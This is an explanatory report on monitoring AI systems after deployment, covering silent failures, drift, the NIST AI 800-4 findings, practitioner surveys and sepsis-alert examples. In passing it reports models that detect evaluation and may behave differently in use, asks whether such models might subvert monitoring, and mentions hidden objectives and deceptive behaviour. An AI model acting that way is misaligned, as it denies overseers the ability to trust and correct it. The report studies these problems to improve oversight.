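# Monitoring AI systems after deployment: drift, logging, incident detection and regulators' expectations

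## Why is an AI system harder to monitor after release than ordinary software?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after an organisation has put it into use, to find out whether it still works, whether it harms anyone, and what happened when something went wrong. Software companies have monitored their products for decades, and much of their practice also applies to AI systems. But that practice relies on failures looking different from successes, and a chatbot's wrong answer usually arrives as quickly as a right one and reads just as fluently.

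*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4), defines "post-deployment" as the period after an AI system goes into at least partial operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. A single survey of fifty users in a pilot would therefore count as post-deployment monitoring. The definition covers the system and the components that interact directly with it, but not wider questions such as how many firms adopt AI.

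### Basic terms

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes the model from the system. A model is a function whose parameters a computer learns from data. The system includes the model and everything that makes it useful: data pipelines, servers, the application that uses the model's outputs, and the people who run the system. The model is often only a small part of the system.

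A provider develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its own work or service, as an airline does when it answers customers through a chatbot bought from another company.

Telemetry is the data a running system sends out about its own operation. Google's *Monitoring* lists the main kinds, including metrics (numbers over time), logs (time-stamped records of events) and traces (which link the steps that served one request). To interpret telemetry, a team needs a baseline, which is the system's measured behaviour at a chosen time, and a threshold, which is the point at which a departure from the baseline calls for action. For example, if 2% of an assistant's conversations ended in a complaint during its first month, and the team investigates whenever the share reaches 4%, the baseline is 2% and the threshold is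 4%. Ground truth is the correct answer or real outcome that someone can judge an output against.

### What conventional monitoring watches

Operators of ordinary software mostly watch four quantities, which engineers call the golden signals. Packt's *Applying monitoring principles in SRE* defines them as latency (how long the system takes to respond), traffic (the number of requests), errors (requests that fail completely or partly) and saturation (how much of its maximum load the system is carrying). Most also check availability (whether the service responds at all).

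These few numbers are enough to detect many failures in ordinary software because a programmer specified what the software should do, and most departures from the specification raise an error. When a database refuses connections, a website that depends on it returns an error code such as HTTP 500, and a monitor can count those codes. O'Reilly's *Monitoring distributed systems*, a chapter on practice at Google, advises that any rule that alerts a human should be simple to understand and represent a clear failure.

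Ordinary software can also fail silently. The same chapter gives the example of an update that wipes out access permissions, so that anyone can read private content while the servers run normally. But everyone agrees on the correct behaviour in that case, so an engineer can write a check that tries to open a private page and expects a refusal. Such checks need an expected result in advance. Google Cloud's *Validate response data* describes a typical tool, which by default judges a web response by its status code and checks the content only if an operator turns on content matching and specifies what to look for. Content matching works well for a page that should always contain the word "Welcome" but badly for an assistant, which can phrase a correct answer in thousands of ways.

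### A wrong refund rule

Suppose a shop's customer-service assistant, which runs on a language model, tells a customer she has 30 days to return a purchase when the shop allows only 14. The response takes 0.8 seconds and returns a success code, traffic and saturation don't change, and the error count stays at zero, because every component ran as programmed. The shop will discover the mistake when the customer tries to return her purchase on day 20, provided she complains and a member of staff connects her complaint with the assistant.

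In a similar real case, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers on 11 November 2022. The chatbot's reply allowed people who had already travelled to apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after the journey. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, sets out what followed. Moffatt applied for the reduced fare on 17 November and then corresponded with the airline to seek a partial refund. On 5 February 2023, 86 days after the conversation, Moffatt emailed a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Three days later a representative admitted that the chatbot had given "misleading words" and said that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02,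 of which $650.88 was damages.

The Air Canada case is useful as evidence about detecting errors, but it proves nothing about language models in particular because the airline gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The correct rule was on the same website, one link away from the wrong one, and the decision does not indicate that the airline knew of the contradiction before a customer sent proof.

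### Five differences from ordinary software

An AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from a specification. A programmer who writes a refund calculator states the rule in code, and a tester can check each output against it, but no line in a language model states the refund rule. There is also no agreed test for some of the qualities people want from a model, such as fairness and safety. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) cite the dispute over COMPAS, a tool in the US criminal justice system that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the tool's false positives, the people it wrongly marked as likely to reoffend, showed racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool met a different standard, calibration across groups, under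 which a given score means the same thing whatever the defendant's race. A monitor would therefore have raised an alarm only if it used ProPublica's standard.

The same input can also give different outputs, partly by design. A language model assigns a score to every candidate for the next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random, with odds that depend on the scores and on a setting called the temperature. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the formula for the probability of drawing token *i*, with score *z*, at temperature *T*:

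$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2 and 1, the software picks the first about 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and about 88% of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the chance of picking the higher-scoring candidate approaches 100%, so a temperature of zero should make the output repeatable.

A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt. Willison (2025) quotes an explanation from *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the batch size varies with the load. A different batch size can change the order in which the graphics processor (GPU) adds up numbers, and because computers round as they go, a different order can give a slightly different score. When two candidate tokens have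 nearly equal scores, this small difference changes which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word. The GPU alone does not cause the variation, as the post shows by repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU with results identical to the last bit. A summary on OpenAI's community forum, under the same title, reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different completions, and only one after the researchers made the calculation independent of batch size.

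The evidence is mixed on how much this variation between runs matters. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites experiments in which accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on one task and got a success rate close to 96% each time, although the individual test cases could differ. The kind of task may explain some of the difference. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that the noise hardly affects tokens whose probability is near 0 or 1 but significantly affects those between 0.2 and 0.8. This complicates monitoring because an average can hold steady while individual answers change. If a customer is given the wrong refund rule, an engineer who retypes the question may get the correct one and conclude that there is nothing to fix.

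Failures are often silent, as with the refund rule. Naveed and colleagues describe systems that stay available and return technically valid responses while their accuracy, fairness or safety deteriorates. This happens with older kinds of machine learning as well as with chatbots. If a data supplier starts reporting income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars, a credit-scoring model will still produce a score for every applicant.

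Recognising a silent failure requires knowing the right answer, which may come late or never. A lender waits months or years to see whether a borrower repays. A bank that blocks a payment as fraudulent may never find out whether it was, because the block prevented the outcome that would have shown this. The obstacles that Rao and colleagues collected from workshops and the literature include a lack of good ground-truth datasets to compare live outputs with. The shop has an easier task because its refund policy is in writing, but a person or program must still check each answer against the policy, and a busy assistant may produce thousands of answers a day.

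An AI system's behaviour also depends on things that other parties change. Customers start asking new kinds of questions, and data suppliers alter their formats. *Stochastic CHAOS* notes that cloud providers may put a new version of a model behind the same name without telling anyone. OpenAI warns its customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies an identifier that helps them track such changes. Ordinary software also depends on outside components, but its developers can usually keep using the same version. Random variation makes these changes harder to detect, because a deployer that gets a different answer to the same request cannot tell from that answer alone whether the provider changed the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* therefore uses a statistical test to decide whether two sets of token probabilities returned by a provider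 come from the same distribution.

### Five places to put a monitor

Naveed and colleagues divide a production system into five layers. The inference layer is the path from a prepared input to the model's output. The agent layer exists only where a language model works through several steps and uses tools, for example to search a database. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the shop's wrong answer.

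| Layer | What a monitor there measures | What it would show in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Completeness, freshness and format of incoming data | An out-of-date policy document, if that was the cause |
| Inference | Quality and safety of outputs, model latency, cost | A mismatch between answer and policy, if someone built a check for it |
| Agent steps | Tool calls, loops, completion of the task | Whether the assistant looked up the policy before it answered |
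| Serving infrastructure | Availability, load, hardware faults | Nothing unusual |
| Application | Task success, user experience, business results | A disputed refund, days or weeks later |

One wrong sentence from a shop's AI system can have several causes. The shop may have loaded last year's policy, the search step may have fetched the rule for another product, or the model may have contradicted the correct text it was given. Each cause needs a different repair, but checking only the final answer does not distinguish them. It also misses cases where an agent reaches a correct answer through needless steps or an unsafe action. Monitoring the application detects the consequences that matter to customers and the business, but it detects them last and gives little indication of where they began.

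None of the 94 sources in the review covers all five layers, and only eight cover four. This is partly because many of the systems in the review have no agent layer to monitor. But the sources also focus heavily on inference, and they give serving infrastructure the least attention.

### Why tests before release do not settle the matter

Providers and deployers test their systems before release, and a thorough test might well have caught the wrong refund rule, but only if testers had asked the right question, possibly many times. If the assistant gives the wrong rule 1% of the time, a tester who asks fifty times has about a 60% chance of seeing no error. If 10,000 customers ask the same question after release, about a hundred will get the wrong rule.

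More testing would reduce that risk, but it would do less about the objections that Vadlamani and colleagues raise in a position paper. A benchmark usually examines a model on its own, whereas the public uses the model inside a pipeline of data sources and other software. Users change their behaviour in response to what the system tells them and find uses that nobody planned for. Companies also have reasons to tune a product to its test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines. Rao and colleagues add a difficulty with no close parallel in most software: some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. The shop can also change its returns policy the day after the tests end.

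Testing before release is still necessary, because monitoring finds many faults only after they have reached users. The repair then has to be quick. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that there isn't enough time to retrain the whole model, so the operator has to look for a smaller correction.

### What carries over from software practice

Rao and colleagues caution that the DevOps tools used for ordinary software and the MLOps tools used for traditional machine learning cover only a small part of what more advanced AI systems need. By 2008, they report, software developers were converging on DevOps, which joins development to operations, builds checks into the whole life of a product and automates much of the testing. MLOps later extended this approach to traditional machine learning, and firms now propose LLMOps and AgentOps for language models and agents.

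The golden signals are still necessary, because an assistant has to be online to be useful. The O'Reilly chapter's distinction between a symptom (what is broken) and its cause (why) also still applies. The chapter's rules for alerts are harder to apply to AI systems. Google's engineers avoid tools that try to learn thresholds automatically, and they warn against waking anyone just because "something seems a bit weird", since people who receive too many alerts begin to ignore them. But without ground truth, an AI monitor can often report only a statistical departure from the baseline.

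Someone still has to decide how large a departure justifies an alert, and engineers can seldom decide it alone. In a Google reliability team of 10 to 12 people, one or two typically work mainly on the monitoring system. For the shop's assistant, the person who knows the refund rules probably works in another department. Naveed and colleagues found organisational and skill gaps, including unclear responsibility for monitoring, in 30 of their 94 sources. The most common complaint, found in 31, was the difficulty of tracing a fault to the component that caused it.

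## What did NIST AI 800-4 find, and do other surveys agree?

NIST AI 800-4, by Rao and colleagues, catalogues the problems that people meet when they monitor AI systems in use. Everyone consulted agreed that organisations need to monitor, but they had few tested methods and no settled vocabulary. Two studies led by Hira Naveed of Monash University in Australia reach much the same conclusion from different material. Unlike the NIST report, they also give figures for how many practitioners monitor their systems and how many monitoring tools anyone has tested.

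### How the report came about

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, started with a reading list in April 2025. Its experts suggested five papers, and staff expanded the list to 23 by following up references and searching the internet. They drafted monitoring categories from these papers. They also gave the abstracts to three language models (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and asked each to propose categories, telling them that about six should be sufficient. The final scheme has six categories, which may partly reflect that instruction.

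CAISI then held three online workshops in April and May 2025. It invited 33 people from US federal agencies to one and 26 experts from universities, companies and civil society to another. The third, with the NIST AI Consortium, a group of outside organisations that work with NIST, had 157 attendees. These figures add up to 216, but the report's appendix gives the total as over 250. At the largest workshop, where people could choose more than one role, about 84 described themselves as academic researchers, 42 as deployers or distributors, 39 as outside evaluators and 24 as providers of computing or hosting. Attendees proposed their own categories before CAISI showed them its draft, which staff revised in response.

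The reading list grew to 87 papers, with a cutoff of June 2025. A paper qualified if it described monitoring in a real application or advanced methods for measuring AI systems in use. Two reviewers labelled each workshop statement by theme and adjusted the themes as patterns appeared. CAISI sorted excerpts from the papers the same way.

Nobody recorded the workshops, so CAISI worked from its hosts' notes, the meeting chat and shared documents. The quotations in the report are therefore close to what people said but not exact. They are also anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether two complaints about missing standards came from two companies or from one person who spoke twice.

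### Gaps, barriers and open questions

Rao and colleagues sort the problems into three types. A gap is an area that researchers have under-explored or that gets too little attention, such as how customers change their behaviour after months with an AI assistant. A barrier is a known obstacle to good monitoring, such as the effort of collecting customers' feedback. An open question is one that nobody has settled, such as how often to check the assistant. The distinction is meant to help people choose what to work on, since a gap may call for research and a barrier for money or engineering.

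The report acknowledges that the boundary between gaps and barriers is blurry. For example, it lists detecting deceptive behaviour by AI systems as a barrier, but NIST's March 2026 web page announcing the report, *New Report*, lists the lack of research on detection methods as a gap.

| Category and its question | Gaps | Barriers |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended? | Systematic comparison of models; baselines and thresholds | Detecting drift and declining performance; missing ground truth; the effort of long-term tracking |
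| Operational: does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Indirect costs beyond computing | Fragmented logs across many machines |
| Human factors: is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Feedback loops between people and AI; users' intentions and perceptions; users' behaviour; who the users are; underused telemetry | The effort of collecting and judging user feedback |
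| Security: is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | None listed | Detecting deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance: does the system adhere to regulations and directives? | Little tracking of terms-of-service violations | A complex and changing set of policies |
| Large-scale impacts: does the system promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit to people; large-scale harm in incident records | Following open-weight models after release |

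Drift (first row) is a change after deployment in the system's inputs, in how inputs relate to correct outputs, or in the system's behaviour. An open-weight model (last row) is one whose parameters anyone can download and run.

The shop's customer-service assistant can illustrate the six categories. Functionality monitoring would check whether it still gives the 14-day refund rule, and operational monitoring would check whether it stays online during a sale. Human-factors monitoring would check whether customers understand its answers and act on them. Security monitoring would look for people who trick it into promising refunds, and compliance monitoring would look for answers that break consumer law. Monitoring for large-scale impacts would check whether assistants at thousands of shops were discouraging customers from claiming money they were owed. The categories overlap, so a wrong refund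 rule could count under several.

The report's longest list is for human factors. One attendee wanted to know whether a system's users were children, doctors or people in elder care, because this changes how much harm an error can do. Operators often lack that information, and they may want to learn it without identifying anyone. Usage records also don't establish what people intended. Tamkin and colleagues, whom the report cites, note this limitation of Clio, a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to study how people use its models. Operators can ask users directly, but most people ignore pop-up surveys and those who answer tend to be unhappy.

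Security has only one entry because the report covers flaw and incident reporting elsewhere. That entry is about models that can detect when someone is checking them, and attendees asked whether such a model might try to subvert the monitoring.

On large-scale impacts, Paeth and colleagues note that any method that counts incidents one at a time may miss a harm that affects thousands of people but is too small to notice in any single case. If an assistant's vague answers cost each of 10,000 customers a few dollars, perhaps none of them would file a report.

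### Problems common to all six categories

Five groups of problems affect every category: trusted methods and tools, visibility, the pace of change, incentives, and resources. This section covers incentives and resources last because they most affect whether monitoring happens at all and other studies offer some evidence on them.

Attendees wanted standards to monitor against and could not find them. Some did not know what to measure, and one asked whether anyone had assessed the monitoring tools on sale. A general standard is hard to write because a useful measure for one application may mean nothing for another. The shop cares how often its assistant's answers match the returns policy, but a hospital needs a different measure for a system that ranks patients by urgency. One attendee said such differences had prevented their organisation from building a common monitoring platform. Kemell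 and colleagues think researchers could have published relevant work under other names, so some of the missing methods may already exist.

Attendees also worried that monitoring methods can expose private data or create security risks, and that their results are uncertain. One attendee complained that people ignore this uncertainty rather than measure and record it.

Visibility is a problem because each party sees only part of the system. A developer doesn't learn how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use and reports back, and the deployer usually can't inspect the model's training data or internal workings. Shah and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. Employers have a simpler version of the problem when staff use personal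 accounts to ask an AI service work questions.

AI products also change faster than the arrangements for monitoring them. Suppliers add features to a product that an organisation has already approved, and the organisation then has to work out, before the features go live, how to monitor them. Manheim and colleagues warn that a standard written today is unlikely to be sufficient in a year. Human review is also difficult because the number of outputs to check grows with the number of users.

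### What remained unsettled

The workshops left basic questions open about who should monitor, what, when, why and how. Attendees did not agree on who is responsible for monitoring or for fixing the problems it finds. Outside evaluations are often one-off events, and one attendee asked how to build something lasting. Attendees also asked whether the monitoring effort should depend on risk, and at what point an AI feature in an ordinary product becomes too minor to need monitoring.

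How often to monitor was also unclear. One person asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Berglund, a researcher the report cites, asks what should trigger a new evaluation and when an organisation may stop re-evaluating a model, for instance after withdrawing it from use. Attendees were unsure how monitoring differs from an audit. They also asked which measures carry over from pre-release testing and how to combine automated and human checks.

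Rao and colleagues do not answer these questions or recommend particular methods. They aimed to document the problems so that others could work on them. An organisation setting up monitoring will therefore find a list of likely difficulties in the report, but no procedure. The report also covers incident monitoring only briefly, because Rao and colleagues see it as a method that serves several categories rather than a category of its own. On its announcement page, NIST invited comments by email while it considered how best to support people who do this work.

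### What the report's counts can show

CAISI counted how often each category came up in the workshops and in the literature. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop quotations than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Operational and compliance monitoring got less attention in both. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors, since workshop participants raised a wide range of problems that papers discuss less.

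That is plausible, but the counts are weak evidence for it. CAISI counted individual quotations from the workshops, so one talkative attendee could add several, but for the literature it counted papers with at least one relevant excerpt, so a paper devoted entirely to human factors counted once. The workshops also don't represent practice as opposed to research, because academic researchers were the largest group at the biggest one. CAISI invited the people at the two smaller workshops, and it built its reading list by expanding from a handful of papers its own experts chose, so a different starting list could have produced a different balance.

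How often people mention a problem is also weak evidence of how serious it is. Operational monitoring may come up rarely because conventional tools already handle much of it, or because the people who run servers did not take part. The report is much better evidence that a problem exists than that it is common or severe.

### How many practitioners monitor their systems?

*Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 people who work with machine learning. Of all respondents, 77% said they monitor systems in production and 23% said they do not. Automated monitoring was the most common approach (47% of all respondents), followed by monitoring by hand (19%), relying on user feedback (9%) and combining these methods (2%).

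An earlier survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, however, found that most models in production had no monitoring. Both results could be right, because someone who monitors one model out of five would answer yes to the 2025 survey's question.

In the 2025 survey, respondents who monitored were more likely to report problems in production. About three-quarters of them had met problems (58% of all respondents monitored and had met problems, while 19% monitored and had met none), compared with about half of those who did not monitor (10% of all respondents against 11%). Monitoring may reveal faults that others miss, or people may start to monitor after something has gone wrong, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

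Declining or incorrect model outputs, which conventional monitoring tends to miss, made up 38% of the problems that respondents described. Slow responses made up 25%, infrastructure faults 14%, security and privacy violations 11%, and unfair treatment of groups 8%.

Naveed and colleagues also asked how long it takes to find and fix a problem. The most common answer was one to two days (44%), and 16% said less than a day. About 40% needed three days or more, including 12% who needed more than a week. These are estimates from memory, and they combine the time to notice a fault with the time to repair it. A week may be acceptable for a film recommender, but in that time a customer-service assistant could give hundreds of people the wrong refund rule.

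The sample limits what we can conclude from these figures, which are some evidence about small teams but very little about the largest AI companies. The researchers recruited 63 people through social media and direct messages, and 28 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Respondents in Pakistan (35%), Australia (23%) and the United States (20%) made up 78% of the total, though the paper puts their share at 85% where it discusses this weakness. Two-thirds worked in teams of ten or fewer, and more than half had three years' experience or less with machine learning. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check the answers.

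Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, cite a review which found that only 9% of the AI healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) included a plan for surveillance after deployment. This doesn't contradict the 77% in the practitioner survey, because a maker can monitor a product without including a plan, and a plan doesn't prove that anyone carried it out. Still, 9% seems low given that medical devices are among the most closely regulated uses of AI.

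Dolin and colleagues describe monitoring of medical AI, where it happens, as sporadic and often manual. Clinicians occasionally check average performance, which can hide a decline in one group of patients. Patients may be harmed before clinicians notice a problem. The paper argues for more rigorous monitoring. It covers only predictive models, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of disease, and does not address how hospitals monitor chatbots.

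### Do the monitoring tools work?

A 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues partly answers the attendee's question about whether anyone had assessed the tools on sale. They searched four academic databases, Google and a preprint server, and found 6,860 distinct items. After screening these and following references, they kept 94 sources, 37 of them academic and 57 "grey" literature, meaning material published outside the usual academic channels. Tool websites made up 39 of the 94. Sixteen sources report on practice and its difficulties, and the other 78 present a monitoring approach or tool.

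Of those 78, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report an offline or controlled one, and nine report an evaluation in live production.

| Evidence offered | Academic sources | Grey sources | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal evaluation | 3 | 42 | 45 |
| Test on a public dataset | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| Test on a private dataset | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| User study | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Live production | 8 | 1 | 9 |

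Only one of the 54 grey sources evaluated its approach in live production, compared with eight of the 24 academic ones. This difference matters because most of what an organisation can buy appears in the grey literature. Vendors' websites tend to describe how widely customers use a product, which doesn't show how many of the failures that matter to those customers it catches. Coralogix claims more than 4,000 teams and Superwise more than 10 billion monitored model outputs. Sentry claims that incidents get resolved 20–30% faster, but the review also counts this as a claim without a formal evaluation.

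With a fixed dataset, a researcher can include known failures and test whether the monitor detects them. Such tests cannot show how many false alarms a team would receive in a month of real traffic, or whether the monitor still works when two components fail together. Live evaluations come closer to showing this, but they measure different things. A detection rate is direct evidence about a monitor, whereas an improvement in the model after the monitor triggered a repair is only indirect, because something else may have caused it. Few of the sources measured effects on staff or on the business.

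The evidence is thinnest for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Of the 50 sources that cover it, 46 are grey literature and 33 are tool websites. Many of these tools use one language model to grade the outputs of another, and the review found little testing of whether these grades match the judgement of users and experts.

The review found that a buyer will seldom find published evidence that a monitoring product detects real faults in use. This doesn't mean that 45 of the 78 approaches don't work, because companies are unlikely to publish experiments on product websites and may have tested their tools privately. The reviewers also excluded methods that had no link to practitioners or real deployments, which left out much laboratory research on drift. They did not grade the quality of their sources or verify the results.

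### Where the lists of problems differ

Attendees at the NIST workshops, the 94 sources in the review and the respondents to the practitioner survey describe many of the same problems, including high costs, difficulty choosing what to measure, and tools that don't suit a particular use. However, these findings are not fully independent. The survey's five authors are among the review's seven, and Rao and colleagues cite the paper by Dolin and colleagues as evidence that ground truth is scarce.

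The differences are more informative. The most common complaint in the review, the difficulty of tracing a fault to the component that caused it, has no separate entry in the NIST report. The closest entry is the barrier of fragmented logs. False and badly prioritised alerts are also more prominent in the review, where 15 sources mention alert quality and thresholds. People meet these problems once a monitor is running, and many participants in the NIST workshops were researchers or evaluators who may never have had to respond to an alert. The NIST report has separate entries for deceptive models and open-weight releases, which are not among the review's 19 challenges.

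The NIST report and the practitioner survey also differ on ground truth. The report treats its absence as a notable barrier, and 15 of the review's sources mention it. In the survey, only 8% of the difficulties concerned the quality or availability of data, including ground truth. Small teams may work on tasks where answers are easy to check, or they may measure only what they can and not think of the rest as a monitoring problem.

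Naveed and colleagues also counted how many sources try to solve each problem. They included approaches that dealt with only part of a problem, so a high count doesn't mean the problem is solved.

| Problem | Sources that report it | Sources that address part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational and skill gaps | 30 | 10 |
| Choosing between coverage, cost and false alarms | 19 | 9 |
| Alert quality and thresholds | 15 | 19 |
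| Missing ground truth | 15 | 8 |
| Linking technical measures to business results | 10 | 3 |
| Lack of monitoring standards | 9 | 2 |
| Recognising and measuring drift | 9 | 18 |
| Cost of monitoring | 8 | 14 |
| Fairness and other ethical concerns | 4 | 17 |

Developers of monitoring methods have worked mostly on technical problems such as drift. Fewer have tried to settle who is responsible for monitoring or what everyone should measure, and solutions to these problems are harder to sell. The review reports that software does most of the detecting and alerting, while people still set up the monitors and investigate the causes. Automated repairs are mainly limited to blocking unacceptable outputs and retraining models.

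The row on fairness is odd because far more sources address the problem than report it. The reviewers think this is more likely to reflect a narrow view of the subject than to show that the field has dealt with the problem, since existing tools concentrate on fairness and safety and pay little attention to wider effects on society.

### Cost and staffing

None of these studies gives a price for monitoring. Attendees at the NIST workshops described significant costs, especially for AI agents that work through long tasks, and said that some organisations avoid monitoring for this reason. In the practitioner survey by Naveed and colleagues, operational overhead made up 40% of the answers to an open question about difficulties. This overhead included learning and adjusting tools, false alarms, computing and storage. Complicated setup made up 31% of the answers and integration with existing systems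 21%. But only 34% of participants, about 31 people, answered the question.

Human checking takes a lot of staff time. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 5,000 conversations a day and an employee needs one minute to check each. Checking them all would take 83 hours, or more than ten full-time staff. Checking 100 would take under two hours, but if 1% of the answers are wrong, there is about a 37% chance that the day's sample will contain no errors. The shop can check more conversations, accept slower detection, or use software for part of the checking and test whether it is reliable.

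The 14 sources in the review that deal with cost mostly propose savings of this kind, by checking a sample that varies with need, using smaller models as graders, or tracking a cheap substitute for the quality of interest. Baker and colleagues, whom the NIST report cites, expect agents to also incur a "monitorability tax", meaning that developers may have to deploy a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, to keep its behaviour open to monitoring.

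Skilled staff are scarce as well. One attendee warned that an organisation without enough AI experts could have blind spots and be overconfident. Engler finds that many US federal agencies lack the capacity to oversee algorithms, and Musser and colleagues say that cybersecurity teams may not recognise an attack on an AI system. But experience alone doesn't seem to change how people monitor. In the practitioner survey, some juniors used automated methods while some experienced people still worked by hand. Respondents who preferred manual monitoring said that automated tools were too complex or did not suit their field. Respondents most often wanted automatic setup of monitors (19% of the choices), just ahead of better monitoring of model performance (18%).

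### Incentives

A company that monitors its product pays the full cost, while many of the benefits go to other people. Attendees at the NIST workshops said that suppliers won't build monitoring features unless customers pay for them, and that developers and deployers have little obligation to consider harm to others. They also described a habit of moving fast even where mistakes have serious consequences. Rao and colleagues report these as participants' views, and nobody has measured how much monitoring these obstacles prevent.

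Even a company that wants to monitor can end up measuring the wrong thing. Attendees mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to lose its value once people are under pressure to improve it. If the shop rewards its support team for a low complaint rate, the team could lower the rate by making complaints harder to file. Attendees also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to look where data is easy to get. A dashboard may track response time in detail because it is easy to record, but show nothing about wrong refunds.

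An organisation's own procedures are sometimes the obstacle. One attendee said that an organisation can take months to approve a field study, even one exempt from the usual rules on human-subjects research, and that the product may have changed by then. Another asked how far anyone can trust companies to monitor their own compliance.

It is even harder to encourage companies to share the results. A company that reports an incident gives competitors and possible litigants information it could have kept private, and gains little in return. Bommasani and colleagues, who grade AI developers on transparency, list trade secrets and legal exposure among the reasons companies stay silent. Other companies that use the same model would benefit most from the report, but they can't ask for it if they don't know an incident happened.

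## What changes after deployment, and when does it make a system worse?

A model's average error depends on the cases it meets as well as on the model itself. Write *x* for an input, *y* for the correct answer or real outcome, *f* for the model, and ℓ for a penalty (say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one). The average error in use is then

$$R=\sum_{x,y}P(x,y)\,\ell(f(x),y)$$

where P(x, y), the joint distribution, is how often each combination of input and outcome occurs. As long as the penalty stays the same, R can rise only if the joint distribution or the model changes. A dataset shift, as *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (2025) defines it, is any difference in the joint distribution between the data a model learned from and the data it meets later. With a chatbot, the model may change too.

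### Covariate shift, concept drift and label shift

The joint distribution is the product of two parts:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$$

P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. For example, a hospital model might take patients' vital signs and blood tests as inputs and alert staff when the risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looks high.

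In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. If the hospital opens a ward for older people, the model receives more readings from patients over 65, but a patient with a given set of readings is as likely to have sepsis as before. The average error can still rise if the model is less accurate for the patients who become more common. For example, if it is right for 90% of younger patients and 70% of older ones, its overall accuracy is 80% when the two groups are equal in size, but 74% when four patients in five are older.

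In concept drift, P(y | x) changes. When a new virus causes the fever and fast breathing that used to indicate a bacterial infection, the same readings correspond to a different risk of bacterial sepsis. Dolin and colleagues use the term only when P(x) stays fixed, though in a pandemic P(x) and P(y | x) change at once.

Label shift is easier to see if we split the joint distribution the other way, as P(y)P(x | y). The outcome becomes more or less common, as flu does with the seasons, but patients who have it look the same as before. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) supplies figures for a worked example. Sepsis occurred in 3.3% of hospitalisations. The model flagged 62% of the patients with sepsis and correctly raised no alert for 87.6% of the others. Bayes' rule then gives the share of flagged patients who had sepsis:

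$$\frac{0.62\times0.033}{0.62\times0.033+0.124\times0.967}\approx 0.146$$

This is close to the 14.5% in the study, or about six false alerts for every true one. If sepsis became half as common and nothing else changed, the share of alerts that were true would fall to about 8%, or twelve false alerts for every true one. Nurses might well conclude that the model had got worse, although it would give each patient the same score as before.

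Whether a change is covariate shift or concept drift can depend on the model's inputs. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) studied sepsis at five Massachusetts hospitals between March 2020 and November 2022. Mortality from sepsis associated with COVID-19 fell from 33.4% to 14.9%, while mortality from presumed bacterial sepsis stayed at 14.5%. For a model that predicts death from the diagnosis alone, the fall in COVID-19 sepsis mortality is concept drift. If the model also received patients' vaccination status and treatment, some of it might be covariate shift.

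Covariate shift and a change in how common a disease is call for different corrections. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues on calibration, the match between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Engineers who mistake covariate shift for a change in how common the disease is can make calibration worse by applying the wrong correction.

### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

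In April 2020 the University of Michigan switched off alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial product, because nurses said they were getting too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues later counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% (953 of 10,159) three weeks before the first COVID-19 case to 21% (1,363 of 6,634) three weeks after it.

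Part of that rise came from the drop in patient numbers. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. With 35% fewer patients, the share would have risen to 14% even if the number of alerts had stayed at 953. But the number of alerts also rose, by 43%.

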